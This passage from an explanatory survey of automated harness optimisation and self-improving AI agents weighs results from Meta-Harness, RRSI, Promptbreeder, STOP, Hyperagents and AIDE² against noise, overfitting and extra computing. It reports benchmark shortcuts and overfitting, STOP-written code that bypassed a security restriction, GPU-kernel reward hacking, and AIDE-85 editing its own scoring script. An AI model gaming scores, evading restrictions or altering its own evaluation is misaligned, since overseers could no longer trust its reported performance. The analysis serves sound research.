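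Suppose the database agent's score has risen from 60 to 76 per cent. If the original harness reaches 64 per cent with three attempts and a vote, extra computation explains 4 of the 16 points. If the new harness falls to 70 per cent without its table of memorised answers, overfitting explains another 6. Better design then explains at most the remaining 6, because the check may have missed some shortcuts.

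Ding and colleagues applied this to Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and a third optimiser, AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering). In the 21 combinations of optimiser, model and benchmark with a statistically significant gain, overfitting explained an average of 54 per cent of the gain and extra computing 14 per cent. These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks, because 13 of the 21 combinations used ALFWorld or a set of mathematics questions, where shortcuts explained most of the gain. On real software bugs, overfitting and extra computing left 54 per cent of the gain unexplained in one combination and at least 94 per cent in the other four.

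That remaining gain does not prove that the design is better. In two of the software cases it made up the whole gain, yet the evolved harness did worse than the original on held-out bugs.

Testing on held-out tasks can miss shortcuts, too. For ALFWorld, the game about household chores, Meta-Harness produced a harness that never called the language model and included a list of where 47 kinds of object are usually found. Such a list works just as well on new tasks from the same game. Ding and colleagues tested Meta-Harness on ALFWorld with five models. They attributed at least 93 per cent of the gain for each model to overfitting, but only one of the five harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

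### Would more attempts have done as well?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared harness optimisation with simpler ways to spend the same budget. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and a bare starting harness that gave the model a shell and nothing else. Each method had a budget of five attempts per task:

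- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the original harness, and the model picks the best.
- Sequential refinement also keeps the original harness, but each attempt starts with a summary of the previous one.
- Harness evolution revises one harness for all the tasks over five rounds. Wang and colleagues used AHE, without the part that looks for existing harnesses elsewhere.
- Harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task between attempts.

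The first comparison hid the tasks' tests from every method, so the agents had to judge their own work. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 69.9 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 68.2 |
| Parallel sampling | 74.7 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0 | 73.0 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
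| Harness evolution | 71.4 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 67.4 |
| Harness scaling | 76.0 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

Harness evolution came last, scoring slightly below a single attempt with the original harness. Most of this shortfall came from GPT-5.4. Only parallel sampling raised the scores of all three models by more than two points.

In the second comparison, the methods could see the test results. The evolved harness scored 69.7 per cent on a single attempt, compared with 67.6 for the original. Parallel sampling, which made five attempts with the original harness, scored 82.0, but it used the tests to pick a successful attempt, which is impossible on a new task without tests. A fairer measure counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded. By that measure, parallel sampling still solved more tasks (82.0 per cent) than the five attempts made during harness evolution (79.0).

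One objection is that a company pays for a harness search once and can keep using the result, whereas parallel sampling requires five attempts on every future task. Even a small gain from the harness could therefore be better value, if it carries over to new tasks.

Wang and colleagues searched for harnesses on 45 tasks, chose one on another 10 and measured it on the remaining 34. The average score across three models was 63.2 per cent both before and after. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Doubling the budget for Opus 4.6 did not help; its score went from 63.3 to 63.0.

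The proposer's edits were mostly sensible. It added rules about producing files early, reminders about the turn limit and checks before finishing. When it could revise a harness for one task at a time, it tended to record fixes for that task, such as the right version of a program to install. A competent agent could often rediscover such fixes during a single attempt, and the hardest tasks stayed unsolved.

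This is good evidence against large gains on Terminal-Bench, but it cannot rule out small ones. With 34 tasks, two runs and three models, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of almost 5 points if the attempts are independent. The harness was chosen using even noisier scores, each based on 10 tasks and with a standard error of about 15 points.

### A large gain on unfamiliar games

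Wang and colleagues got the opposite result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games that come without instructions. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules, including what counts as winning. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with a person. This time the starting harness was a well-engineered one called VISTA, with its memory switched off, and the agent could revise the harness while playing:

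| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and automatic triggers | 77.5 | 38.2 |

With Opus 4.8, the full version scored higher than the fixed harness in 19 of the 25 games. The agent wrote about 11 tools per game and used them about 130 times.

In one game, Terra kept misreading small symbols on the screen. When it could revise only its memory, it completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could change the full harness, it wrote a tool that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions.

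The gain comes from adapting to each game and does not amount to a better reusable harness. Wang and colleagues did not try to find one harness that works across games, and a tool for matching one game's symbols may be useless in the next. The agents also had the same limit of 2,000 game actions, but writing and running tools did not count towards it, so the agents that could change more may have used more computing.

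Wang and colleagues suggest that a better harness can raise Terminal-Bench scores only a little. A shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks the models can solve, and the remaining failures may come from the models' limits. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) offers a way to check this, because it sorts failures by whether a harness edit or further training removes them. The games are harder and less familiar than the Terminal-Bench tasks, and they give detailed feedback after each move. On five other long games, starting from the Claude Code and Codex harnesses, the average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

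### Why do other studies find held-out gains?

Several optimisers have raised scores on tasks not used in the search. *HarnessOpt-Bench* found gains on separate test tasks, and Self-Harness improved scores on hidden tasks in all nine combinations of model and benchmark that Zhang and colleagues tested. Weaker models, poorer starting harnesses and less strict splits could each explain why these results differ from Wang and colleagues' result.

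Model strength explains part of it. Zhang and colleagues' models solved fewer than half of the Terminal-Bench tasks at the start, which left them more room to improve than Wang and colleagues' models had. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* tested how gains vary with strength by pairing six inner-agent models with several proposers. It scored each task before the proposer saw the trace, so the updates could not contain lessons from that task. The table gives each model's score in per cent, first with the original harness and then with the updates that helped it most:

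| Inner agent's model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 → 8.0 | 3.6 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 → 40.0 | 25.0 → 29.3 | 4.7 → 5.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 → 42.0 | 28.0 → 35.0 | 0.0 → 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 → 68.4 | 42.4 → 46.0 | 5.8 → 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 → 76.0 | 54.0 → 57.2 | 24.4 → 27.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 → 76.8 | 61.0 → 64.6 | 25.6 → 31.4 |

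On software bugs and tool use (MCP-Atlas), models of middling strength gained most. The pattern is less clear on SkillsBench, which tests the use of skills in many fields. Haiku 4.5 gained most there and Qwen3-235B gained least. Each final score is the best result from three proposers, so luck inflates it, just as it does when the best of 20 harnesses is chosen. The Claude models' true gains on software bugs may therefore be smaller than the measured 2 to 3 points.

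The weakest model often failed to use what the proposer had written. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25 per cent of its attempts, compared with 96 per cent for Opus 4.6. When the models did load a skill, Qwen3-32B followed its advice 14 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 76 per cent of the time. In one task, Qwen3-32B treated a skill's instructions as a finished script and stopped when the script failed, without trying the alternatives listed in the skill.

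The choice of proposer mattered much less. The best and worst of seven proposers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and the small Qwen3.5-9B came first on SkillsBench. This seems to contradict *HarnessOpt-Bench*, where Opus 5 was clearly the best optimiser. The most likely reason for the difference is that the proposers in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* could change only skills, prompts and memory, while those in *HarnessOpt-Bench* could rewrite the harness code, which is harder to do well.

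A poor starting harness makes gains easier to achieve, as *HarnessOpt-Bench* and Shah and Kathrotia's experiment both showed. But the starting point does not explain why Wang and colleagues' results differ from Zhang and colleagues', because both teams began with very bare harnesses on nearly the same benchmark. The gain probably depends on how much the bare harness holds a particular model back. GPT-5.4, for example, solved three quarters of the tasks with only a shell.

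Studies also differ in how they separate search tasks from test tasks. Self-Harness used its hidden tasks to help select edits, while Wang and colleagues kept their test tasks out of the search. Search scores can be much higher than test scores. In *DarwinX* (2026), the score on the search tasks rose from 50.5 to 100 per cent, but the final harness solved only 28 of 41 held-out tasks (68 per cent). Claude Code solved 27, so the harness had no clear advantage. *HarnessCompass* (2026) has a more informative split, with 50 software bugs for the search and 450 for the final test.

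The studies are easier to reconcile if the typical gain for a strong model on new tasks is only a few points. Wang and colleagues could easily have missed a gain that small with only 34 test tasks.

### RRSI

Results from *RRSI* support this. RRSI, short for Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement, limits how closely a harness can adapt to its search tasks. Any part of the harness may change, but the system restricts both the proposals and the acceptance rule:

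1. The proposer may combine up to three or four edits in one version at the start, but only one by the end. This makes it easier to tell which edit caused a change in the score. The proposer also sees a record of earlier edits and their results.
2. Before testing, a model reads the changed code and rejects anything specific to the benchmark, such as task names or answers.
3. The system runs the original harness repeatedly to measure how much its score varies by chance. A new version must score no lower than the best so far minus this margin, and a rise within the margin earns little or no credit.
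4. A version that uses more tokens must have a gain large enough to justify them.
5. If edits to a part of the harness have brought no gain for several rounds, the system tells the proposer to remove them.

In one run on Terminal-Bench, two versions added similar reminders for the agent to check its work. The system kept the one that gained 3.9 points and rejected the other, which gained 1.7 points but cost 26 per cent more.

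The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark used for the search, where Gemini 3.5 Flash's score rose 14.1 points, from 64.6 to 78.7 per cent. The same harness added 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gains were 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified. The largest gain on any unseen benchmark was 4.7 points, on JobBench, a set of professional tasks.

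The experiment with office work also compared RRSI with other optimisers. All of them searched on 120 legal tasks with Opus 4.8. The researchers then tested the harnesses on 40 other legal tasks and on three unseen benchmarks of professional work:

| Harness | Search tasks | Held-out legal tasks | Unseen benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
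| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI without its restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

All the optimisers improved by about two points on the held-out legal tasks, so those tasks barely distinguish the methods. Only RRSI gained more than one point on the unseen benchmarks. A second run of RRSI's whole search averaged 43.7 on those benchmarks, so its result was not due to a lucky search.

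The difference came from what each method put in its final harness. Meta-Harness added a 730-word working method that restated how the legal benchmark awards marks. TTHE added about 8,500 words of instructions, some of which applied only to marking up legal documents. RRSI accepted only four edits out of 32 tested versions. These edits make the agent check its finished file for faults such as missing figures, which is useful in other kinds of work too.

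Removing either kind of restriction lowered the average on the unseen benchmarks, to 41.9 without the limits on proposals and to 41.0 without the limits on acceptance. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) tries to prevent overfitting in another way, by drawing each batch of search tasks from five benchmarks so that an edit has to suit them all.

RRSI leaves open the question Wang and colleagues raised about extra attempts. Its harness used 2.42 million tokens per attempt on the legal tasks, 55 per cent more than the original harness. The researchers did not test the original with that many tokens, so it might have achieved part of the gain without any search.

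### Choices made before the search

Optimisation can also fail because of how engineers set it up. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, cite a survey in which only 9 per cent of agent systems used any automated design, even counting simple help with prompts. They think a major reason is that engineers have to guess which program to start from, how much of each trace to show the proposer and how many tasks to show it at once.

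In the experiments, no setting was best for every task. When a model wrote programs to play Atari games, revising the program after every action worked better in four games, and revising it after longer stretches worked better in the other four. In prompt optimisation, the best number of examples per revision was one for some tasks, three for others and five for the rest.

It is less clear whether the starting program affects the result. Nie and colleagues had a model improve machine-learning code that began either as one function or as several. On one task, the best program that started as several functions beat 86.6 per cent of human entries, while the best that started as one function beat 72.7 per cent. But these were the best of five runs, and the average accuracies were almost identical, at 79.69 and 79.65 per cent.

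Nie and colleagues' test on agent harnesses has the same weakness. They tried 18 combinations of starting harness, trace length and number of tasks, and scored each on 15 command-line tasks. The scores ranged from 33 to 80 per cent, which they interpret as evidence that results depend on the set-up. But the average was 53 per cent and a score on 15 tasks has a standard error of about 13 points, so the best of 18 equally good combinations would reach about 77 per cent by luck. The 18 scores varied slightly less than expected from chance alone.

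Nie and colleagues also propose a rule for dividing the limited text a proposer can read between more tasks and longer traces. If a task's description is as long as 12 steps of a trace, the proposer should get about eight steps per task and as many tasks as then fit. They derived the rule from command-line tasks and tested it on software engineering, where it came within 0.8 points of the best setting at each of five text budgets. But they tested only three settings per budget. When they instead derived the rule from software engineering and applied it to command-line tasks, it fell 18.5 points short of the best setting at one budget.

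## What happens when the optimiser can rewrite itself?

An edit that made an optimiser better at diagnosing failures would improve all its later edits, including those to itself. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) develops this idea for a program that can replace any part of its own code, but only after proving that the replacement is worth making.

The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a searcher that looks for proofs. It also contains axioms, which are formal statements about its hardware, its own code, its environment and its rewards. Its aim is to maximise

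$$u = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\Big]$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ is the present and $T$ is the end of the program's life. The searcher writes candidate replacements and tries to prove that switching to one of them now gives a higher $u$ than leaving the code alone. Once it has a proof, the program switches, and the new code may contain a different searcher.

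If the program leaves its code alone, it continues searching and might find something better. A proof that justifies a switch must therefore also show that waiting would not be better. This is why Schmidhuber can show that each switch is the best available, given the axioms. However, the program must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that any consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. A real computer would also miss improvements whose proofs take too long to find.

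No harness optimiser could meet this condition. Proving that the line about listing columns helps the database agent would require axioms describing how a model with billions of weights responds to that line and which questions managers will ask. Later systems therefore run the changed version on some tasks and check its score.

Testing is practical, but a score is only a noisy sample. It also covers much less than Schmidhuber's comparison, which counts everything the new code would do, including its future rewrites. A score usually measures only how well the current agent does its tasks. If an edit made the database agent's optimiser much better at reading traces but left the agent unchanged, the agent's score would stay the same.

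### Opening up more of the optimiser

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, made the instructions for rewriting a prompt editable. A language model produces a new task prompt $P'$ from an old one, $P$, by following a mutation prompt $M$. It can also produce a new mutation prompt by following a further instruction, $H$:

$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P), \qquad M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M)$$

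The plus sign means joining two texts. One mutation prompt has the model restate an instruction without using any of the original words. $H$ is always "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:".

Promptbreeder keeps a population of 50 units, each with a mutation prompt and usually two task prompts. It picks two units, scores their task prompts on 100 random questions, and replaces the loser with an altered copy of the winner. A mutation prompt survives if the task prompts in its unit keep winning, but it is never tested directly.

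Promptbreeder scored 83.9 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80.2 for OPRO. Promptbreeder's best prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". Removing the steps that let the system rewrite its own instructions lowered scores in nearly every test. Rewording the task prompts at the start helped more than any other of these steps, including the later evolution of mutation prompts. People still fixed $H$, the scoring, and the contest between units.

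Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, extended self-editing from prompts to the optimiser's code. They call this program an improver, $I$. It takes a solution $s$, a scoring function $u$ and a language model $L$, and returns a solution that should score higher. The first improver simply asks the model for several candidates and returns the best. STOP scores an improver by the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks $D$, then gives the improver its own code to improve:

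$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big), \qquad I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

This is closer to Schmidhuber's comparison than Promptbreeder's contest is, because $\hat{u}$ directly measures how well the program improves other things. It does not measure how well the program improves itself, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that the two skills can differ.

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden rule labels each string, some of the labels are wrong, and the solution has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, average accuracy on new instances rose over the first three rounds. The model wrote improvers that used well-known search methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, though some of its code also bypassed a security restriction. Zelikman and colleagues then tried an improver from the fourth round on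 five other tasks without further changes. It beat the original improver on all five, scoring 75 per cent against 21 on a logic problem but only 22.1 against 20.6 on an assignment problem. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model, both made their improvers worse over successive rounds.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions. In each round, the system picks a version from the archive and gives a language model that version's code and the log of a task it attempted. The model is prompted to suggest one general improvement, and the chosen version then makes that change to its own code. People set the prompt, how the archive works and the rule for picking versions, and the agent does not change them. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the system raised its score from 0.142 to 0.307.

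The DGM relies on the fact that the test and the self-editing are both programming tasks, so a higher test score suggests a better editor. Zhang and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* that this would not work for an agent that writes poetry, since writing better poems would not help it edit code. A successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses the mismatch between present scores and future improvement differently. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by a measure taken over all of a version's descendants.

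### How Hyperagents works

Zhang and colleagues removed the DGM's fixed prompt in their hyperagents. Each hyperagent is a single Python program containing a task agent, which does the tasks, and a meta agent, which edits the program. The meta agent can edit every file, so it can also rewrite itself.

The researchers deliberately started with very little. The first task agent makes one model call and returns the response. The first meta agent is a model with a command line, a file editor and a single instruction, to modify any part of the code. It also receives the location of earlier results and the number of rounds left. Each round has four steps:

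1. The system picks one or more parents from the archive.
2. Each parent's meta agent edits a copy of the whole program.
3. The system tests the new task agent on a few tasks, then on the rest if it does well enough. If not, the remaining tasks count as zero.
4. If the new program runs, it goes into the archive, whatever its score.

The acceptance rule is therefore much looser than SkillOpt's or GEPA's. Most of the selection happens in step 1, where version $i$ has a weight of

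$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the version's score, $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three highest scores in the archive, and $n_i$ is the number of working versions already made from it. The chance of picking a version is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If the database agent had an archive of four versions, the chances might be:

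| Version | Score | Working children | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | 0.60 | 1 | 11% |
| B | 0.76 | 2 | 18% |
| C | 0.70 | 0 | 42% |
| D | 0.64 | 0 | 29% |

B has the highest score, but the system has already tried it twice, so C is more than twice as likely as B to be the next parent. Even A has some chance, so the search can return to an old version if the newer ones don't lead to improvements.

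The score comes entirely from the task agent, so a better meta agent spreads only if its descendants do well at their tasks. Similarly, the spread of a mutation prompt in Promptbreeder depends on the task prompts around it.

In the main experiments, the hyperagents could change their prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control code, but not the model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds or the rule for picking parents. Zhang and colleagues held these fixed for safety, to prevent the agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable.

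### What the hyperagents learned

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 100 rounds on two jobs at once. In one, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function, which is code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The training task was to make the robot walk, and the held-out task was to make it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores from five runs:

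| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, first meta agent makes every edit | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM, adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement, because the starting agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the format that the scoring code required. One later version that accepted 99 per cent of papers was right 49 per cent of the time, so an agent could get about half the answers right just by fixing the format and always giving the same verdict. A more meaningful baseline is an existing AI reviewer designed by people, which scored 0.630.

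The row with the first meta agent is the best evidence that self-editing helped. Without self-editing, the system could still edit the task agent 100 times, but it usually failed even to fix the format of the paper reviews. However, this meta agent had only a one-line instruction. The hand-adapted DGM was a tougher comparison, and its scores were not significantly different from the hyperagents'. On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267, similar to the DGM's result.

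The meta agents also wrote tools for their own use. One recorded every version's scores and calculated whether they were improving. Another kept a memory file, with a note that version 55 had been the most accurate at reviewing but was too harsh, and that version 64 was better balanced but less accurate. After version 66 accepted 94 per cent of papers, the meta agent noted that an earlier edit had overcorrected and wrote stricter criteria.

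People designed similar aids for SkillOpt's proposer, including its notes and its buffer of rejected edits. The hyperagents developed theirs without being asked to. This is an achievement, but it may not give them an advantage over an optimiser that already has such tools.

### Does a better optimiser help with a new task?

If the meta agents had become better optimisers in general, they should also help with unfamiliar tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. From each of the five earlier runs, they chose the hyperagent whose descendants had improved most over it, giving less weight to improvements that took more generations.

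Each hyperagent then had 50 steps to produce a better grader. The researchers kept its meta agent fixed during this test, so the result would depend on what it had already learned. The measure was the test score of the best new grader, chosen on validation tasks, minus the score of the starting one. They also transferred the two parts of the hyperagent separately:

| Part transferred | Median gain | Lowest of five runs | Highest of five runs |
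|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The lowest gain with a transferred meta agent was 0.54, while the highest gain with neither the meta agent nor the task agent transferred was 0.13. Transferring the task agent alone helped only occasionally, so the meta agent was clearly responsible. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM gained nothing in the same kind of test. These results are the strongest evidence so far that a system can improve its own optimiser in a way that carries over to new work.

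The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting grader scored zero, again because of its output format, so part of the 0.630 comes from making its answers readable. A grader designed by people scored 0.670 on the same test. It would have been useful to also test a starting grader whose format already worked. Zhang and colleagues also counted steps rather than the amount of computation, and an evolved agent could make more model calls per step than the original, within a time limit.

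The researchers next let the hyperagents keep editing their meta agents for 200 rounds on grading. The transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.550 to 0.720), while those that started from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680). The difference is not statistically significant. The transferred agents improved faster early on, but the others nearly caught up. The researchers say this supports the possibility that improvements compound over time, though it would fit equally well with a head start that fades.

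Zhang and colleagues also let the agents edit the rule for picking parents, starting from random choice. In every run, the agents soon wrote a version of the upper confidence bound, a formula that adds a bonus for options with few tests. Some runs also increased exploration when scores stopped rising. The average score across paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the original handwritten rule, but none of these differences is significant. The agents could evidently recreate good textbook methods, but they did not beat a simple rule that people had already tuned.

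### AIDE²

AIDE² improves research agents, which write and test code to raise a measurable score, for example by training a more accurate model. Srikanth and colleagues work at Weco AI, which makes the main baseline agent in their comparisons. They call it AIDE-human because Weco's engineers developed it over two years. The inner agent began as AIDE-0, a stripped-down version of Weco's older research agent.

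On each task, the inner agent sees a public score for every program it tries. It keeps revising until it has spent a fixed amount of money, then submits one program. The outer loop scores that program on private data and averages the scores over all the tasks. A new agent becomes the current best only if this average, called its grade, is higher than any before it. The fixed budget means that an agent can't get a better grade by spending more.

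An inner agent might find a program that fits quirks of the public data, but this would not improve the agent's chances of selection unless the program also did well on the private data. This mattered in practice, since about a quarter of the rejected agents that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score.

In the main run, AIDE² went through 100 versions, including the original, in eight days. It accepted seven changes, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four changes.

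Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement, but the later changes all came from AIDE-human, running on Claude Opus 4.7, and not from the accepted agents. The main run therefore used a fixed optimiser, as Meta-Harness does, although the agent being improved was also an optimiser. The inner agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash throughout.

The original agent, AIDE-0, always built on its highest-scoring program and put the whole history of the run into its prompts, which sometimes outgrew the model's context window. The final agent, AIDE-85, uses an upper confidence bound to divide its attempts among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite". Every five steps, it also revises its best program under a different strategy. Its prompts contain a short summary instead of the full history, plus a list of common errors if at least 15 per cent of its programs have failed.

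Some of the new code does nothing useful. One accepted rule reduces the scores of programs that stand out from the other top programs, to avoid picking a lucky result. Srikanth and colleagues replayed this rule on the held-out runs and found that it never changed which program the agent chose.

### How good were the new research agents?

The grade of 0.778 is the highest of many noisy measurements, so luck probably inflates it. Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks that played no part in selection. ALE-Bench has programming-contest problems, MLE-Bench has machine-learning competitions, FML-Bench has research code, and the task from WeatherBench 2 is to improve a weather-forecasting program. AIDE-47 is the version that was best halfway through the run. The table includes standard errors, and higher scores are better:

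| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE-0 | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| AIDE-47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| AIDE-85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| AIDE-human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The improvement over AIDE-0 is convincing, but the comparison with AIDE-human is mixed. AIDE-85 clearly beat AIDE-human on ALE-Bench, but AIDE-human was a weak baseline there, doing no better than the stripped-down AIDE-0. AIDE-85 and AIDE-human tied on FML-Bench, where Srikanth and colleagues have independent evidence that AIDE-human is strong. AIDE-85's lead on MLE-Bench is about one standard error. The weather result looks large but comes from one task and three runs per agent.

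AIDE-85 again beat AIDE-0 on ALE-Bench when run with two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. On MLE-Bench, the choice of harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

Most of the progress came by version 47. AIDE-85 beat AIDE-47 on ALE-Bench, but the later accepted changes brought no clear gain on the other three benchmarks.

### Reward hacking and the repaired script

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on a kind of task that the search had not used. The agents rewrote GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and saw how fast each one ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a kernel as a case of reward hacking if it was more than 2 per cent faster by itself but lost over half of that speed-up inside the training program or crashed there.

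The rate fell from 55 per cent for AIDE-0 (21 of 38 cases) to 39 per cent for AIDE-47 (15 of 38) and 32 per cent for AIDE-85 (12 of 38). AIDE-human's rate was 39 per cent (15 of 38). The fall from 21 cases to 12 is probably real, but with so few cases, the difference of three between AIDE-85 and AIDE-human could easily be chance. The definition also includes honest mistakes, such as writing a kernel that happens to work badly inside a larger program.

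Srikanth and colleagues emphasise that the loop never optimised for less reward hacking. This is true of the kernel test, but choosing agents by private scores favoured programs that still worked outside the conditions the agent could see. AIDE-85's prompts also remind the model that a hidden test will decide the score. Either could explain the improvement, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The result suggests that selecting on hidden scores can steer a search away from reward hacking, but selecting on public scores might have had the opposite effect.

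AIDE-85 also contains a repair to part of its own evaluation. The private scoring script for one task had a bug that made every test case fail if any one crashed. The new code prevents this, and the agent described the change as a narrow, low-risk fix. Srikanth and colleagues note that the agent repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it.

The fix seems sensible, but it means that an edit to the inner agent could affect how the outer loop scored that agent. Versions with and without the fix were not tested in quite the same way, so their grades are not strictly comparable. A different edit might have changed the scoring to raise the grade without improving anything.

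### Is the improved agent a better optimiser?

Srikanth and colleagues tried using one of the new agents, AIDE-47, as the optimiser. In what they call the ignition test, AIDE-47 proposed the changes in three runs and AIDE-human proposed them in another three. All six runs started with AIDE-47 as the agent to improve and lasted 50 steps.

The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE-47 as the optimiser and 0.782 with AIDE-human. AIDE-47 approached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE-human, so it may work faster. But the results varied a lot between runs, and Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive. More runs would have been too expensive, because every step requires a complete evaluation of a research agent.

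The test suggests that AIDE-47 was not much worse at the job. The outer loop had selected it partly for this kind of work, because one of the three families of selection tasks was improving other agents' harnesses. The test gives no evidence that the self-improvement had begun to compound.

### An agent as its own optimiser

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* uses the same agent to attempt tasks and to optimise the harness from the start. Its author, the independent researcher Qiankai Xu, gave each model a 49-line harness with a short prompt, a command line and a basic loop. In every round, the agent attempts 60 new tasks from five benchmarks. The same model, running on the same harness, then reads all the records in a fresh session and edits the harness. Each edit therefore also changes the agent that proposes the next one, as in Self-Harness.

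Xu's loop keeps a new version, regardless of its score, if the edit touches only the harness and stays within a limit on added lines, and if the new version completes a trial run with a stand-in for the model. The line limit falls from 500 in the first round to 100 in the fifth. The table gives average success rates on held-out tasks after five rounds, in per cent. The commercial harness is Claude Code for the GLM models and Codex for the GPT models.

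| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness | Commercial harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 60.6 | 59.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | 54.8 |

The two stronger models gained about five points and matched harnesses built by professional engineers. Three runs with Sol gave averages between 60.2 and 61.0, so its result was not a lucky run. The gain for GLM-5.3-Flash could be due to chance.

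Much of the improvement came from fixing basic faults. The original harness put the full output of every command into the conversation, and one long output could make the next request too large for the model. All four models added a limit on output in the first round. The limit raised Sol's score on BrowseComp-Plus, which was not used in the search, from 34 to 90 per cent. Across four other new benchmarks, the average gain was only 1.6 points, within the margin of error.

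Luna's decline shows how self-editing can go wrong. In the first round, it added code that deleted old messages when the conversation became too long. The code could delete the user's requests, so the agent kept searching for information it had already received. Xu found that Luna misdiagnosed these longer runs as pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. The share of tasks that ran out of time rose from 6 to 31 per cent. Luna was also running on this harness when it diagnosed the problem, which may have made the diagnosis worse.

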